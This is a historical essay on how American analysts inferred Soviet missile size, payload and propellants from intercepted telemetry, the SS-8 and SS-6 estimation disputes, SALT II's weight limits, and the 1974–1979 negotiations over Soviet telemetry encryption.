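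Tank-level readings could also reveal size, because they sometimes showed a slow ripple from liquid sloshing in the tank. As long as the liquid is more than one tank diameter deep, the rate of sloshing depends only on the tank's width and the acceleration. For a round tank, the standard formula is D ≈ 0.093 a/f², where D is the diameter in metres, a the acceleration in metres per second squared and f the number of waves per second. At 2 g, liquid sloshes about 0.78 times a second in a tank 3 metres across and about 0.87 times a second in one 2.4 metres across. If analysts knew the accelerometer's scale, they could therefore calculate the tank's width in metres, not just another ratio.

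The liquid level in a tank falls steadily through the straight part, then faster near the end of the burn, when it reaches the curved or conical bottom. Analysts could estimate the tank's length relative to its width from the shape of that change and the time each part took to empty. A tank 3 metres across and 6 metres long holds about 42 cubic metres, which is 48 tonnes of liquid oxygen or 64 tonnes of nitric acid. Analysts who misidentified the oxidizer would therefore get the weight wrong even with the right dimensions.

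When everything worked, analysts could divide the weight of propellant by the burning time to get the flow rate. They could then multiply the flow rate by K1 to get the starting weight of the stage and everything above it, and by K2 to get the thrust. In the middle row of the table, 20,000 kg burned in 145 seconds is 138 kg a second, so the stage and everything above it weighed 28,000 kg at the start, and the thrust was about 42,000 kg.

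Brandwein listed some cruder ways to get at size:

- The propellant in the upper tank has to reach the engine through a long pipe that passes the lower tank. Like an organ pipe, it vibrates at a lower pitch the longer it is. By comparing the pitch with those of American missiles, analysts could estimate the length of the pipe, and therefore of the lower tank.
- One kind of Soviet level sensor drew a series of humps as the liquid fell. When analysts learned the length of one missile's tank by other means, they could work out how far the level dropped for every eight humps, and then use the humps to measure the tank of any missile that carried the same sensor.
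- Large engines seemed to take longer to shut down than small ones. The time the chamber pressure took to fall gave a rough idea of the thrust, good enough to tell an engine the size of those on the Saturn space rocket from one the size of those on the Titan missile.
- The whole missile vibrated, at a rate that changed as it emptied and jumped when the nose separated. Analysts got very little from this, because a missile is too complicated to treat as a hollow tube.

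He also warned that mistakes spread in the same way as successes, since each result fed into the next.

### The SS-8: 160,000 pounds or 660,000

In the spring of 1961, American analysts thought they understood the two Soviet ICBMs they had seen. The SS-6 was so large and its liquid oxygen so awkward to handle that the Soviets were unlikely to deploy many. The SS-7, which first flew on 2 February 1961, was smaller, carried about 4,500 pounds, half as much as the SS-6, and burned propellants that could stay in its tanks. Then on 9 April the Soviets launched a third type, later called the SS-8. Brandwein's *The SS-8 Controversy* describes the argument that followed.

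One group, which included the Air Force, thought that the SS-8 must be enormous. They reasoned that the Soviets already had a small new missile, so a second one made sense only if it did something else, such as carrying a bomb of tens of megatons. Soviet leaders were boasting of such weapons at the time. The paths of early flights also seemed to lead back to the massive pad built for the SS-6. In October 1961 the Soviets fired two SS-8s into the Pacific, and American instruments briefly recorded the glow of one reentry vehicle. Scientists working for the Air Force used this recording and telemetry from the reentry to calculate the vehicle's drag, and from that they estimated its weight at about 25,000 pounds.

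Others doubted it. The second stage's telemetry closely resembled that of a stage the Soviets had used to launch a probe to Venus. That stage's engine had a thrust of about 65,000 pounds, far too little for a 25,000-pound payload. Two of the tests came only three days apart, which seemed too soon for a giant rocket. The drag calculation assumed that the reentry vehicle was a cone with a rounded tip, so it would be wrong if the vehicle had the more complicated shape that American designers preferred.

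One dispute was over whether the SS-8's engine shutdown times showed how big the missile was. On a graph of known engines, shutdown time ran from 0.09 seconds for an American engine of 16,000 pounds' thrust to 0.54 seconds for one of 1,500,000 pounds. The SS-8's second-stage engine always took between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds to shut down, which corresponded on the graph to a thrust of 45,000 to 100,000 pounds. Analysts who thought the missile was big replied that shutdown time depends on the valves and that no law of physics connects it to thrust. They produced records of a large American engine that had shut down in a fraction of its usual time after engineers fitted a new valve. They were right about the physics, but the SS-8 was not a big missile.

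Early in 1963 the agencies' joint estimate gave two possible weights for the SS-8. If the missile was small, it weighed about 160,000 pounds (73 tonnes) and carried a 3,500-pound warhead. If it was large, it weighed about 660,000 pounds (300 tonnes) and carried a 17,500-pound warhead. The large version was about four times as heavy, but the warhead's share of the total weight was similar, at 2.7 per cent compared with 2.2 per cent. Telemetry reveals proportions better than absolute size, so it was unlikely to settle the question easily. Brandwein compared the problem to working out what a car is like only from its dashboard dials. An engineer could tell that it had a petrol engine rather than a steam engine, but would struggle to say whether the engine was the size of a Volkswagen's or a Cadillac's.

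Officials then called in outsiders. A three-day debate in Alabama in the spring of 1963 changed nobody's mind. That summer, six scientists under Marvin Stern, an aviation executive, spent a week in Los Angeles reviewing the evidence. They concluded that the second-stage engine was probably small, in which case the payload was only 4,000 to 5,000 pounds. In October the agencies adopted that view, although the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency insisted in a footnote that a nose cone of 10,000 pounds or a little more was still possible. In November 1964 the Soviets drove a missile through Moscow in their annual parade. Its size and shape matched only the SS-8, and its reentry vehicle had to weigh between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds.

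Stern's panel also looked at the SS-7 and found the evidence on it was no better. Analysts agreed that the SS-7 was small largely because they had been expecting a small missile when it appeared. Brandwein suspected that if the SS-8 had flown first, the big argument would have been about the SS-7. He advised following the data and distrusting reasoning from what the Soviets must need.

Institutional interests made this harder. Albert Wheelon, who led analysis of Soviet telemetry for a contractor before he joined the CIA, described an earlier dispute in an interview published in Dietel's *Charting a Technical Revolution*. The Air Force's official position was that a certain Soviet missile, whose name is redacted, was large, and Wheelon said it refused to circulate his team's results because they contradicted that position. The contractor gave up the contract. In the summer of 1960 the CIA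 took over the work as Project EARSHOT and promised to publish the findings whether or not it liked them.

Smith attributes most of the agencies' arguments over Soviet missiles to an abundance of data, which left more room for different readings. Their joint estimate of 1959 contained no disagreements about missiles, while the October 1964 estimate, made with more data, contained several. This explanation doesn't fit the SS-8 well, because Brandwein says there was too little data on it to support more than tentative conclusions.

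### The SS-6: the wrong fuel and the right payload

American stations recorded many SS-6 flights, because the missile first flew in 1957 and the Soviets kept using it as a space launcher. On some flights they recorded telemetry from well before lift-off until impact. Analysts could not check their conclusions until 1967, when the Soviets exhibited the rocket at the Paris Air Show. *The Case Of The SS-6* (Wonus, 1969) reviews what the analysts had got wrong.

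The SS-6 has a central stage with four boosters strapped around it. Sensors in the central stage's two tanks showed the fuel and oxidizer levels falling at about the same speed. Analysts assumed that the tanks were equally wide, as they would have been on an American missile, and concluded that the engine burned equal volumes of fuel and oxidizer. From that ratio and the specific impulse, they inferred that the missile used liquid oxygen and an amine fuel. In Paris they saw that the lower tank was much narrower than the upper one, to make room for the boosters. The true ratio was about 1.6:1, which meant liquid oxygen and kerosene, as the Soviet government had said all along.

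The volume a tank loses each second is its cross-section times the speed at which the level drops, and the cross-section grows with the square of the width. A tank only 26 per cent wider than the other (the square root of 1.6 is about 1.26) therefore makes a true ratio of 1.6:1 look like 1:1, and analysts could not have detected the difference in width from the level traces.

In other cases the telemetry contained the answer, but the analysts rejected it. American designers used different nozzles on first-stage engines than on upper-stage engines, which changes the specific impulse. The analysts assumed that the Soviets did the same, so they estimated the boosters' specific impulse by scaling down the central stage's. But the Soviets used nearly the same engine in both places, as data from the engine channels had indicated. The error also made the analysts' figures for the rocket's weight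 and thrust wrong. Some analysts had read the evidence correctly, and Wonus complained that colleagues with faith in the "divine righteousness of domestic design concepts" had outvoted them.

The analysts also failed to see that each engine had several combustion chambers, though this mistake was partly due to missing data. Soviet engineers usually monitored each chamber separately, but only on a missile's earliest flights, and the Americans had no recordings of the SS-6's engines from those flights.

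Yet the estimate of the payload, the most important number, was correct. Because the Americans had telemetry from the pad, they were certain of the accelerometer's scale, and therefore of the central stage's specific impulse and performance. They had measured these directly, without needing to know which fuel the engine burned or how wide the tanks were. Their estimates of the boosters' shape, the fuel and the structure's weight rested on guesses about how engineers build rockets, and most of those guesses were wrong.

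Wonus thought the data were good enough to give an accurate picture of the whole rocket, and blamed the errors almost entirely on the analysts' judgement. He recommended that analysts base any necessary assumptions on earlier Soviet designs, and seldom on American ones. This would have worked for the engines, because the Soviet missile tested just before the SS-6 also had several chambers per engine. It would have helped less with the tanks, because the Soviets had not built a missile with strap-on boosters before.

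## Which SALT II limits depended on telemetry

SALT II limited several of the weights that analysts estimated from telemetry. But its best-known limits were on the number of launchers, which the United States could check without recording test flights. The table sorts the main limits by the evidence available to American analysts.

| Limit | Main evidence | What telemetry added |
|---|---|---|
| Number of launchers and heavy bombers | Satellite photographs | Nothing |
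| Number of launchers for MIRVed missiles | Test flights to identify the missile type, then photographs to count its launchers | Signs of the release manoeuvres |
| Reentry vehicles per missile | Radar near the impact area | Signs of practice releases |
| Length and diameter | Satellite photographs | A rough cross-check from the size of the tanks |
| Number of stages, liquid or solid propellant | Telemetry, radar, infrared sensors | Usually enough by itself |
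| Launch-weight and throw-weight | Telemetry, with help from radar | The most direct measurement |
| Weight of a reentry vehicle | Radar and ships' sensors, telemetry | The vehicle's share of the payload |

### Counting launchers

In NTI's text of the treaty, the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers was to fall to 2,250 from the start of 1981. The treaty also extended the ceiling of 1,320 on launchers for MIRVed missiles to include bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. Within that number, at most 1,200 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 of those could be for ICBMs.

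Launchers are much easier to see than missiles. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote in *Reflections: The SALT Process* (1979) that a land-based launcher is only a hole in the ground, and that warheads kill people. Satellites can't count missiles in a warehouse, and the treaty did not limit how many a country could make. Instead, it barred each side from keeping spare ICBMs at launch sites and from developing ways to reload a silo quickly.

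In *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman examined the treaty limit by limit. New silos were hard to hide because a government had to dig holes, bring in equipment and build control facilities. Missile submarines were more than 300 feet long, and the Soviets built them at a few known shipyards that satellites watched. Milburn and Watman conservatively allowed that the Soviets might hide about 100 extra ICBMs, about 4 per cent of the 2,250 ceiling. In its *Principal Findings* (1979), which drew on classified evidence, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the United States could monitor most of the counting limits with high or high-moderate confidence if Soviet practices did not change.

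### How the treaty counted MIRVs

A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Even a good photograph of the missile might not have shown the number, because the Soviets had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 both with one reentry vehicle and with MIRVs.

The negotiators dealt with this by counting missiles by type. If a missile type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for such a missile counted as a MIRV launcher, apart from test and training launchers. So did all the ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Launchers for MIRVed missiles that were built or substantially changed after the treaty came into force had to look different on the outside from launchers for other missiles.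 American analysts therefore needed to observe test flights to learn which types were MIRVed, but after that they could count launchers from photographs.

The rule relied on the Soviets testing MIRVs before deploying them. Milburn and Watman thought this was a safe assumption, because replacing one warhead with several changes how a missile flies in ways that engineers could not accurately simulate.

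The treaty also froze the number of reentry vehicles on each existing type of ICBM at the largest number it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979. That number was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The one new type of ICBM could carry up to ten, and an SLBM up to fourteen.

A government could have tried to get round these numbers in its tests. The platform that releases the reentry vehicles, for example, could have aimed at twelve targets in turn but released only ten vehicles, which would have given engineers much of what they needed to deploy twelve. The treaty therefore limited release manoeuvres in a test, whether or not a vehicle left the platform. In Bennett and Kupperman's *The Battle over Verification* (1979), a printed debate over the treaty, Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that several SS-18 tests had included such "blank shots". He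 said that radar in Turkey tracked the manoeuvres and that intercepted telemetry also revealed them. A radar at Shemya, which he thought could detect a basketball, tracked the objects that came down.

Telemetry could also help analysts tell a real release from a simulated one, because acceleration is thrust divided by mass. Suppose a platform and its cargo have a mass of 6,000 kg and the platform releases a 400 kg reentry vehicle. At the same thrust, its acceleration rises by about 7 per cent (6,000/5,600). If the platform performs the manoeuvre without releasing anything, its acceleration does not change, and releasing a light decoy would hardly change it. Telling reentry vehicles from decoys was useful because the treaty exempted decoys, provided that the manoeuvres for releasing them differed from those for reentry vehicles.

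### One new type, and the 5 per cent rule

Under SALT I, American negotiators had relied on silo limits to keep the Soviets from replacing light ICBMs with heavy ones. The Soviets then fitted the SS-19 into silos built for the much smaller SS-11, after enlarging them only slightly. SALT II limited the missiles as well as the silos. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light, meaning that neither its launch-weight nor its throw-weight could exceed that of the SS-19.

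An ICBM counted as new unless it matched one that had flown by 1 May 1979. It needed the same number of stages, and each stage had to burn the same kind of propellant, liquid or solid, as the corresponding stage of the older missile. Its length, largest diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight each had to be within 5 per cent of the older missile's.

The Carter administration first wanted to ban almost any change to existing ICBMs, including new guidance systems and reentry vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). The Soviets objected, and so did the Defense Department, which was planning its own improvements. Officials also realized that changes of less than 5 per cent would be hard to detect with photography and other remote sensing. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the 5 per cent rule in 1978. Soviet negotiators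 then suggested restricting only increases, which would have left them free to develop smaller missiles, but the final rule restricted decreases as well.

The permitted new type had no older missile to match, so it needed a different baseline. Engineers often change a design during testing, so the treaty let them alter the missile's dimensions and weights until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Only the number of stages and the kinds of propellant had to stay the same from the first launch. After the baseline launch, each dimension and weight had to stay within 5 per cent of its value at that launch. Each government had to tell the other the dates of the first launch and the baseline launch.

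The last twelve launches before the cut-off also had to be within 10 per cent of one another. Suppose their throw-weights ranged from 2,000 to 2,200 kg. With a baseline of 2,100 kg, all twelve missiles would be within 5 per cent of it, but the treaty had no formula for deriving a baseline from twelve different values. If the 25th missile was the lightest and its 2,000 kg became the baseline, the upper limit would be 2,100 kg, and the heaviest missile in the series would exceed it.

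The baseline was fixed, so neither side could enlarge a missile by 5 per cent and then by another 5 per cent. A missile could be more than 5 per cent lighter than the baseline only if it carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, in which case it could also carry less propellant. An analyst who noticed that a missile had become 10 per cent lighter therefore had to find out why.

### How light a warhead could be

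A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, a 400 kg releasing device and a single 300 kg reentry vehicle would have 300 kg to spare. It could carry a second 300 kg vehicle without any change to its rocket stages.

The treaty tried to prevent this by setting minimum weights for the reentry vehicles on existing types of ICBM:

- If a missile carried several reentry vehicles, none could weigh less than the lightest one that type had already carried in a test.
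- If a missile carried one reentry vehicle and had no device for aiming it, the vehicle could not weigh less than the lightest one on any of that country's MIRVed ICBMs.
- If a missile carried one reentry vehicle and had an aiming device, the vehicle had to weigh at least half the throw-weight.

Under the last rule, the single vehicle in the example would have had to weigh at least 500 kg, leaving no room for a second one of that weight. The Federation of American Scientists said the rule used half because analysts had seen in tests that reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight of most American and Soviet ICBMs. The releasing device, its propellant, the guidance system and any decoys made up the rest.

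This rule suited telemetry better than the 5 per cent rule because it concerned a proportion, not an absolute weight. If the vehicle was exactly half the total weight when it separated, the acceleration of what remained would double at the same thrust. If it was 40 per cent, the acceleration would rise to only 1.67 times its earlier value. Analysts would have needed a recording of the engine running both before and after the release, and to allow for propellant the device had already burned. For example, if a missile started with a 450 kg vehicle and a 550 kg device, and the device burned 100 kg before the release, the vehicle would then be half the remaining weight. The acceleration would double, although the vehicle was only 45 per cent of the original throw-weight.

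### A narrow limit and uncertain measurements

The United States could check compliance with part of the 5 per cent rule from satellite photographs. For a missile 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, 5 per cent is a metre of length but only 10 centimetres of width. Milburn and Watman estimate that the finest detail in these photographs was 15 to 30 centimetres, so a change in length would have been much easier to see than a change in width.

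Weight was harder to determine. In the example from the last section, an analyst works out that a missile's second stage and payload together weigh 8,000 kg at burnout, and assumes that 1,600 kg of this is the empty stage. That leaves a payload of 6,400 kg, 5 per cent of which is 320 kg. If the empty stage really weighs 1,920 kg, a fifth more than assumed, that error alone uses up the whole 5 per cent. A 5 per cent error in the estimated propellant weight would do the same.

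The treaty named the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM and the SS-18 as the heaviest ICBM of all, but gave no figures for their launch-weight or throw-weight. Each government had to rely on its own estimates of the other's missile weights, often based on old recordings. The United States, for instance, never obtained complete data on the weights of the SS-13, a Soviet ICBM first tested in 1965.

Any comparison of two missiles therefore contained two errors. Suppose analysts' estimates are typically off by 5 per cent for each missile, and the errors are independent. The estimated difference between the missiles would then typically be off by √(5² + 5²), or about 7 per cent. Two identical missiles would appear to differ by more than 5 per cent nearly half the time, and a missile that was really 10 per cent heavier would appear to be within the 5 per cent limit more than one time in five. If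 the typical error was only 2 per cent per missile, identical missiles would appear to exceed the limit about 8 per cent of the time, and the heavier missile would appear to be within it about 4 per cent of the time.

Recording more flights reduces random errors but not errors from mistaken assumptions, such as the wrong weight for an empty stage. Some of these errors would cancel out if analysts made the same ones about both missiles, but this was less likely when they had studied the missiles fifteen years apart with different equipment.

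### How necessary was telemetry?

The Senate committee found that limits on missile characteristics were far harder to monitor than limits on numbers. It thought the United States could monitor most of the limits on characteristics with high to moderate confidence by combining many collection systems, but some only with low confidence. The White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a statement issued the same day, said the findings confirmed that the treaty was "adequately verifiable", a phrase the committee had not used.

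The Federation of American Scientists, which supported SALT II, called telemetry a "secondary, redundant" source in 1984. It argued that satellites, radars, ships and planes could check most of the significant limits, and that even complete encryption would not seriously threaten American security. It accepted that telemetry was important for measuring throw-weight and reentry-vehicle weight, but thought the Soviets would gain little by cheating on those limits because they could legally make their missiles more accurate, which mattered more.

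Milburn and Watman also argued that the overlap between sources made cheating very risky. A secret new weapon would have to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing it at each stage, the chance of missing it at all four would be about 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, and it concerns only noticing that a new missile exists, which is much easier than showing that the missile is 6 per cent too heavy.

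Bennett thought that the Shemya radar could also be used to estimate throw-weight, by tracking the warheads as they fell. But that method also requires knowing a warhead's size and shape, and Air Force scientists who used it had been badly wrong about the SS-8. Radars were much better by 1979, but a reentry vehicle still made up only about half the throw-weight.

Others thought that nothing could replace telemetry for some limits. Bennett's opponent, Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, said that the loss of the Iranian stations had virtually ended American checks on throw-weight and engine performance. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) quotes an official who worried mainly about fuel-flow data. A test produced about 50 channels of telemetry, and if the Soviets encrypted the ones for fuel flow, analysts would have trouble working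 out range, launch-weight and throw-weight. The official was less concerned about accuracy, because the treaty did not limit it and the United States had a secret way to measure it without telemetry. In practice, it was hard to separate the channels relevant to the treaty from the rest, because analysts identified some channels by comparing them with others.

In 1984, a secret American report on Soviet compliance took the strongest position. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz 1985) quotes its finding that there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data" on the tests of three new missiles, the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. Officials thought encryption particularly impaired checks on the permitted characteristics of new and modernized ICBMs.

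The administration that produced the report could see classified evidence that the Federation could not, but it disliked the treaty. Both sides thought telemetry mattered most for weights, and they disagreed mainly about how much the weight limits mattered. The size of a violation also affected how easily it could be detected. In the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), President Reagan declared that there was convincing evidence that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type, even though the Soviets had encrypted telemetry from its tests. American officials put its throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's, according to Gertz (1986). A difference that large would stand out even if the estimates were 10 per cent off, whereas a missile 6 or 8 per cent over the baseline could easily have passed as compliant.

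## How the limit on encryption was negotiated, 1974 to 1979

The Soviet Union could hide most of what American analysts learned from telemetry by encrypting it. In one standard method, engineers load the missile and their own ground station with the same long list of random numbers. If the readings and the random numbers all run from 0 to 99, the missile adds the next random number to each reading and drops the hundreds, so a reading of 37 with a random number of 81 goes out as 18. The ground station subtracts 81, adds back the 100, and recovers the 37. An eavesdropper who receives 18 learns nothing about the reading, because each possible reading would produce 18 with exactly one random number, and every random number is equally likely.

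Because every reading gets a fresh random number, the acceleration curve turns into noise, and so do the bumps and shutdowns that helped analysts recognize other channels. Nobody can break the method as long as the engineers keep the list of numbers secret and use it only once. In April 1979 an official told Robinson that the Soviets were using a one-time code for their telemetry, which made it "all but impossible" to decipher.

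### The first encrypted tests

Accounts differ on when the Soviets started encrypting telemetry. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) dates the first encryption of some channels to the mid-1970s. But Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, reported that the Soviets did not encrypt their telemetry until July 1978. Robinson's account explains most of the difference. He wrote that the Soviets stopped after the United States complained about encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission under SALT I, then resumed in the tests of 1978.

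According to the Federation of American Scientists, in the 1978 tests the Soviets encrypted, for the first time, information that would help the United States work out throw-weight and the characteristics of reentry vehicles. Officials who dated the problem from 1978 may have been thinking only of this kind of encryption.

One common explanation for the early encryption is espionage. Christopher Boyce was a clerk at TRW, which built the RHYOLITE satellites. In 1975 he began copying secret documents, which his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. Police arrested both men in January 1977. The Soviets already knew about the stations in Iran, but those stations missed the first part of each flight. Soviet engineers may have assumed that nobody could intercept telemetry from that part, although the RHYOLITE satellites could.

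The dates fit this explanation only loosely. A sale that began in 1975 can't explain encryption that began in 1974, and a date of "the mid-1970s" leaves either order possible. It would also be odd for the Soviets to stop encrypting after an American complaint if they had just learned how much the Americans could hear.

A second leak explains Soviet encryption even less well. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviets the manual for the KH-11 satellite. Robinson reported that Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called this a serious blow to verifying arms limits. But the KH-11 took photographs, so encrypting radio signals would not have protected against it.

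The simplest explanation is that telemetry contains military secrets, such as a missile's accuracy, which governments like to protect. An American weapons expert told Robinson he thought the Soviets had started looking for ways to keep test data from the Americans once they discovered how heavily the United States relied on intercepting it. The Soviets may have learned this partly from the negotiations, because the Americans kept pressing for a limit on concealment.

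### Negotiating without the word

For several years under Nixon, Ford and Carter, American negotiators were under orders not to say "telemetry" to the Soviets, according to the Washington Post, to protect secret intelligence capabilities. They therefore had to argue for a ban on "deliberate concealment measures", the phrase from SALT I, without naming the measure that worried them most. The Americans could discuss telemetry only after a Soviet negotiator used the word himself.

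While the rule applied, American negotiators could not propose wording about encryption or cite a particular test as an example of what a treaty should forbid. The rule concealed little, since the Soviets had been looking at the antennas in Iran for years, though it probably helped to hide how well analysts could tell one channel from another. That worry continued after the subject had been raised. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States remained hesitant to discuss telemetry in detail for fear of revealing its monitoring capabilities. The American proposals also revived the old Soviet suspicion that verification was a cover for collecting military secrets.

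### What the Americans wanted

In July 1977 or shortly before, senior Carter administration officials discussed encryption at a meeting of the Special Coordination Committee, the White House committee that handled such questions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, led the committee. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, Defense Secretary Harold Brown, chief arms negotiator Paul Warnke, and Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, were among those present. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that they decided to push for a ban on "all forms of telemetry denial", which included encapsulation as well as encryption.

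Turner reserved judgement on whether to raise this with the Soviets yet. The summary gives no reason, but he may have been reluctant to draw attention to what the CIA was collecting. He later became the main advocate of a full ban, so his doubt was presumably about timing. At the same meeting, Brown asked how to raise the camouflage netting that the Soviets had put up at Tyuratam. The officials disagreed about whether SALT I covered it but agreed to bring it up under both SALT I and SALT II.

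Negotiators gave up on the full ban. According to the Washington Post, the Americans thought the Soviets would never accept one. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a full ban would have restricted American tests too. Miller (1985) likewise concluded in *Salt Shakers*, an article on Soviet compliance, that both governments preferred to protect their right to encrypt. These reasons are compatible, and the United States certainly had an interest in encryption. According to the Federation, it had encrypted telemetry from some shorter-range missiles and a single-warhead ICBM, as well as performance data on a missile-defence radar.

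The Air Force had once planned to go much further with encryption. In July 1972, two months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, Brandwein (1972), in *Note to Mr. Duckett From David S. Brandwein*, told Carl Duckett, the CIA's head of science and technology, that he was "really worried" because he had heard that the Air Force's missile organization meant to encrypt telemetry on all American missile tests by 1974. Brandwein had explained in 1964 how to identify the channels in Soviet telemetry. The reply to his enquiry described a somewhat narrower plan, under which the Air Force would encrypt the data that counted as classified once engineers had processed it.

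A question attached to the note, probably also Brandwein's, raised the possibility that the plan would violate the ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment. Brandwein wanted the Air Force to change its mind, and suggested that Duckett raise the matter with John Foster, the Pentagon official who had initiated the order, or with one of the groups that dealt with SALT.

He gave only a legal reason for a CIA analyst to care whether the Air Force encrypted its own tests, but routine American encryption would also have made it very hard to object to Soviet encryption. The Air Force evidently didn't carry out the plan in full, since in 1984 the Federation could list only a few American cases. If the plan had gone ahead on schedule, the United States would have begun routine encryption at about the time the Soviets first tried it.

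### From July to early December 1978

In Geneva on 12 July 1978, Vance offered the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a package of limits on new and existing missiles. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the package included restrictions on changes to individual stages and caps on reentry vehicles much like those later in the treaty. The two delegations were still working out how to define a new type of missile.

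On 29 July, 17 days later, the Soviets tested an SS-18 and encrypted much of its telemetry. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, published that December, reported that the July tests took place in the Pacific and that the encryption covered the data from the warheads. Officials later told Kaiser that the missile was a version of the SS-18 with one very large warhead, which had been giving the Soviets trouble. They therefore had an ordinary reason to hide its data, apart from any concern about the treaty.

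The Americans proposed a common written understanding of which test data a country could encrypt, and the Soviets rejected it that October, as Beecher (1978) reported in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating*. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, wrote that he had told Brezhnev he was disappointed at "backward movement" on two subjects, one of them telemetry. The phrase implies that the Soviets had been closer to the American position before October.

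Turner called for a total ban only after this rejection, according to Beecher's sources, but senior officials had already settled on one in 1977, so he was reviving an earlier American position. He warned that if the Soviets refused a ban, he would be duty-bound to tell the Senate how hard it would be to verify the treaty. This gave him leverage with the White House, because such testimony from the CIA's director could have lost the administration many of the 67 Senate votes it needed.

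### Three days in Geneva

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva on 21 December 1978, hoping to settle the last issues so that Carter and Brezhnev could meet in January. That day the Soviets tested another SS-18 and again encrypted the telemetry.

The State Department's records show that Vance was asking for less than the complete ban on encryption that Time supposed he was demanding. On the morning of 22 December, he told Gromyko that, as he understood the previous day's conversation, the two sides could agree on a principle that banned the denial of telemetry when it impeded verification. He then repeated the American wording of that principle.

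Gromyko replied with a revised Soviet draft whose key word was "provided". Presumably it left each side free to encrypt provided that doing so did not impede verification. He stressed that this created an obligation, and that the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes about it. Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, was not yet satisfied, because Gromyko had not expressly acknowledged that denying telemetry could impede verification or directly withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification.

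That claim would have left the clause with no effect. The clause banned only encryption that impeded verification, and if telemetry had nothing to do with verification, encrypting it could never do so. Vance therefore planned to seek an example of encryption that Gromyko would agree was banned. Meanwhile he had the heads of the two delegations, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, look at the language, and he made clear that any change to the American text would need Carter's approval.

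On 23 December the two ministers met for three hours, mostly alone and without interpreters, and the atmosphere was worse than the day before. In private, Vance read out a paragraph of his instructions stating that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. "Gromyko did not contradict," Vance reported. He added that Gromyko had reaffirmed that he accepted the modified language and would recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee.

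The only known record of this exchange is Vance (1978), another *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*; the State Department's historians found no other. The exchange was of some value to the Americans, because Gromyko was a careful negotiator and knew why Vance was raising a specific test. But Gromyko's silence was not agreement, and the Soviet government could later deny that it had accepted the American reading without contradicting anything he had said. Vance mentioned only the July test. The second test had taken place just two days before the exchange, perhaps too recently for analysts to have reported on it.

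Carter wrote in the corner of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time." The January summit did not take place.

### From the warning to the summit

In January 1979, to make up for what Gromyko had left unsaid, the administration told Moscow that the test of 21 December had jeopardized America's ability to verify the coming treaty, and that similar encryption under the treaty would violate it. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, reported the warning on 1 February and said that the Soviets had not answered. Officials told him the December wording was ambiguous because it did not specify which information was necessary for verification. They hoped a concrete example would clarify it.

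Turner had pressed Carter in several conversations to take a firm line, although other agencies doubted that it would be useful. Some of Burt's sources accused Turner of exaggerating the importance of the data and so setting back the treaty.

The administration also sent the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a note in which Vance stated that the treaty should ban any encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21". The Federation of American Scientists reports that Dobrynin accepted the note but that the Soviets refused to acknowledge directly that such encryption would violate the treaty in future. The Federation doesn't date the note, but it was probably sent around April 1979, because Kaiser's officials said that the two sides settled the issue that month and Robinson mentions meetings between Vance and Dobrynin in Washington early in the month.

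According to State Department records, Gromyko was still arguing about the compromise wording on 22 December, a day after the second SS-18 test. The records don't support the Federation's account, which puts that wording before both tests, as though they had upset an existing agreement. Most likely, the ministers reached a provisional wording in December and the Americans spent the following months attaching examples to it.

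In April the Soviets tested the same version of the SS-18 and encrypted its telemetry again. The news came out when John Lofton, a conservative journalist, asked at a White House briefing about a test in which, he said, 29 of 31 channels had been encrypted. A Senate aide critical of the treaty then gave Kaiser more details. Officials replied that the test had come before the agreement on encryption, and that the United States didn't care if the Soviets encrypted tests of this old missile "for the next 10 years". To them, the important point was that the Soviets had accepted a ban on encrypting tests of new or modified missiles.

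The figure of 29 out of 31 is uncertain because sources disagree about how many channels a Soviet missile test used. Others give 40 to 60, and Kaiser gives more than 1,000. An engineer can send many slowly changing measurements over one radio channel by sampling them in turn, so a count of measurements can be much higher than a count of channels. Kaiser's officials said the Soviets had encrypted only the information from the reentry vehicle, so 31 may be the number of channels the reentry vehicle used.

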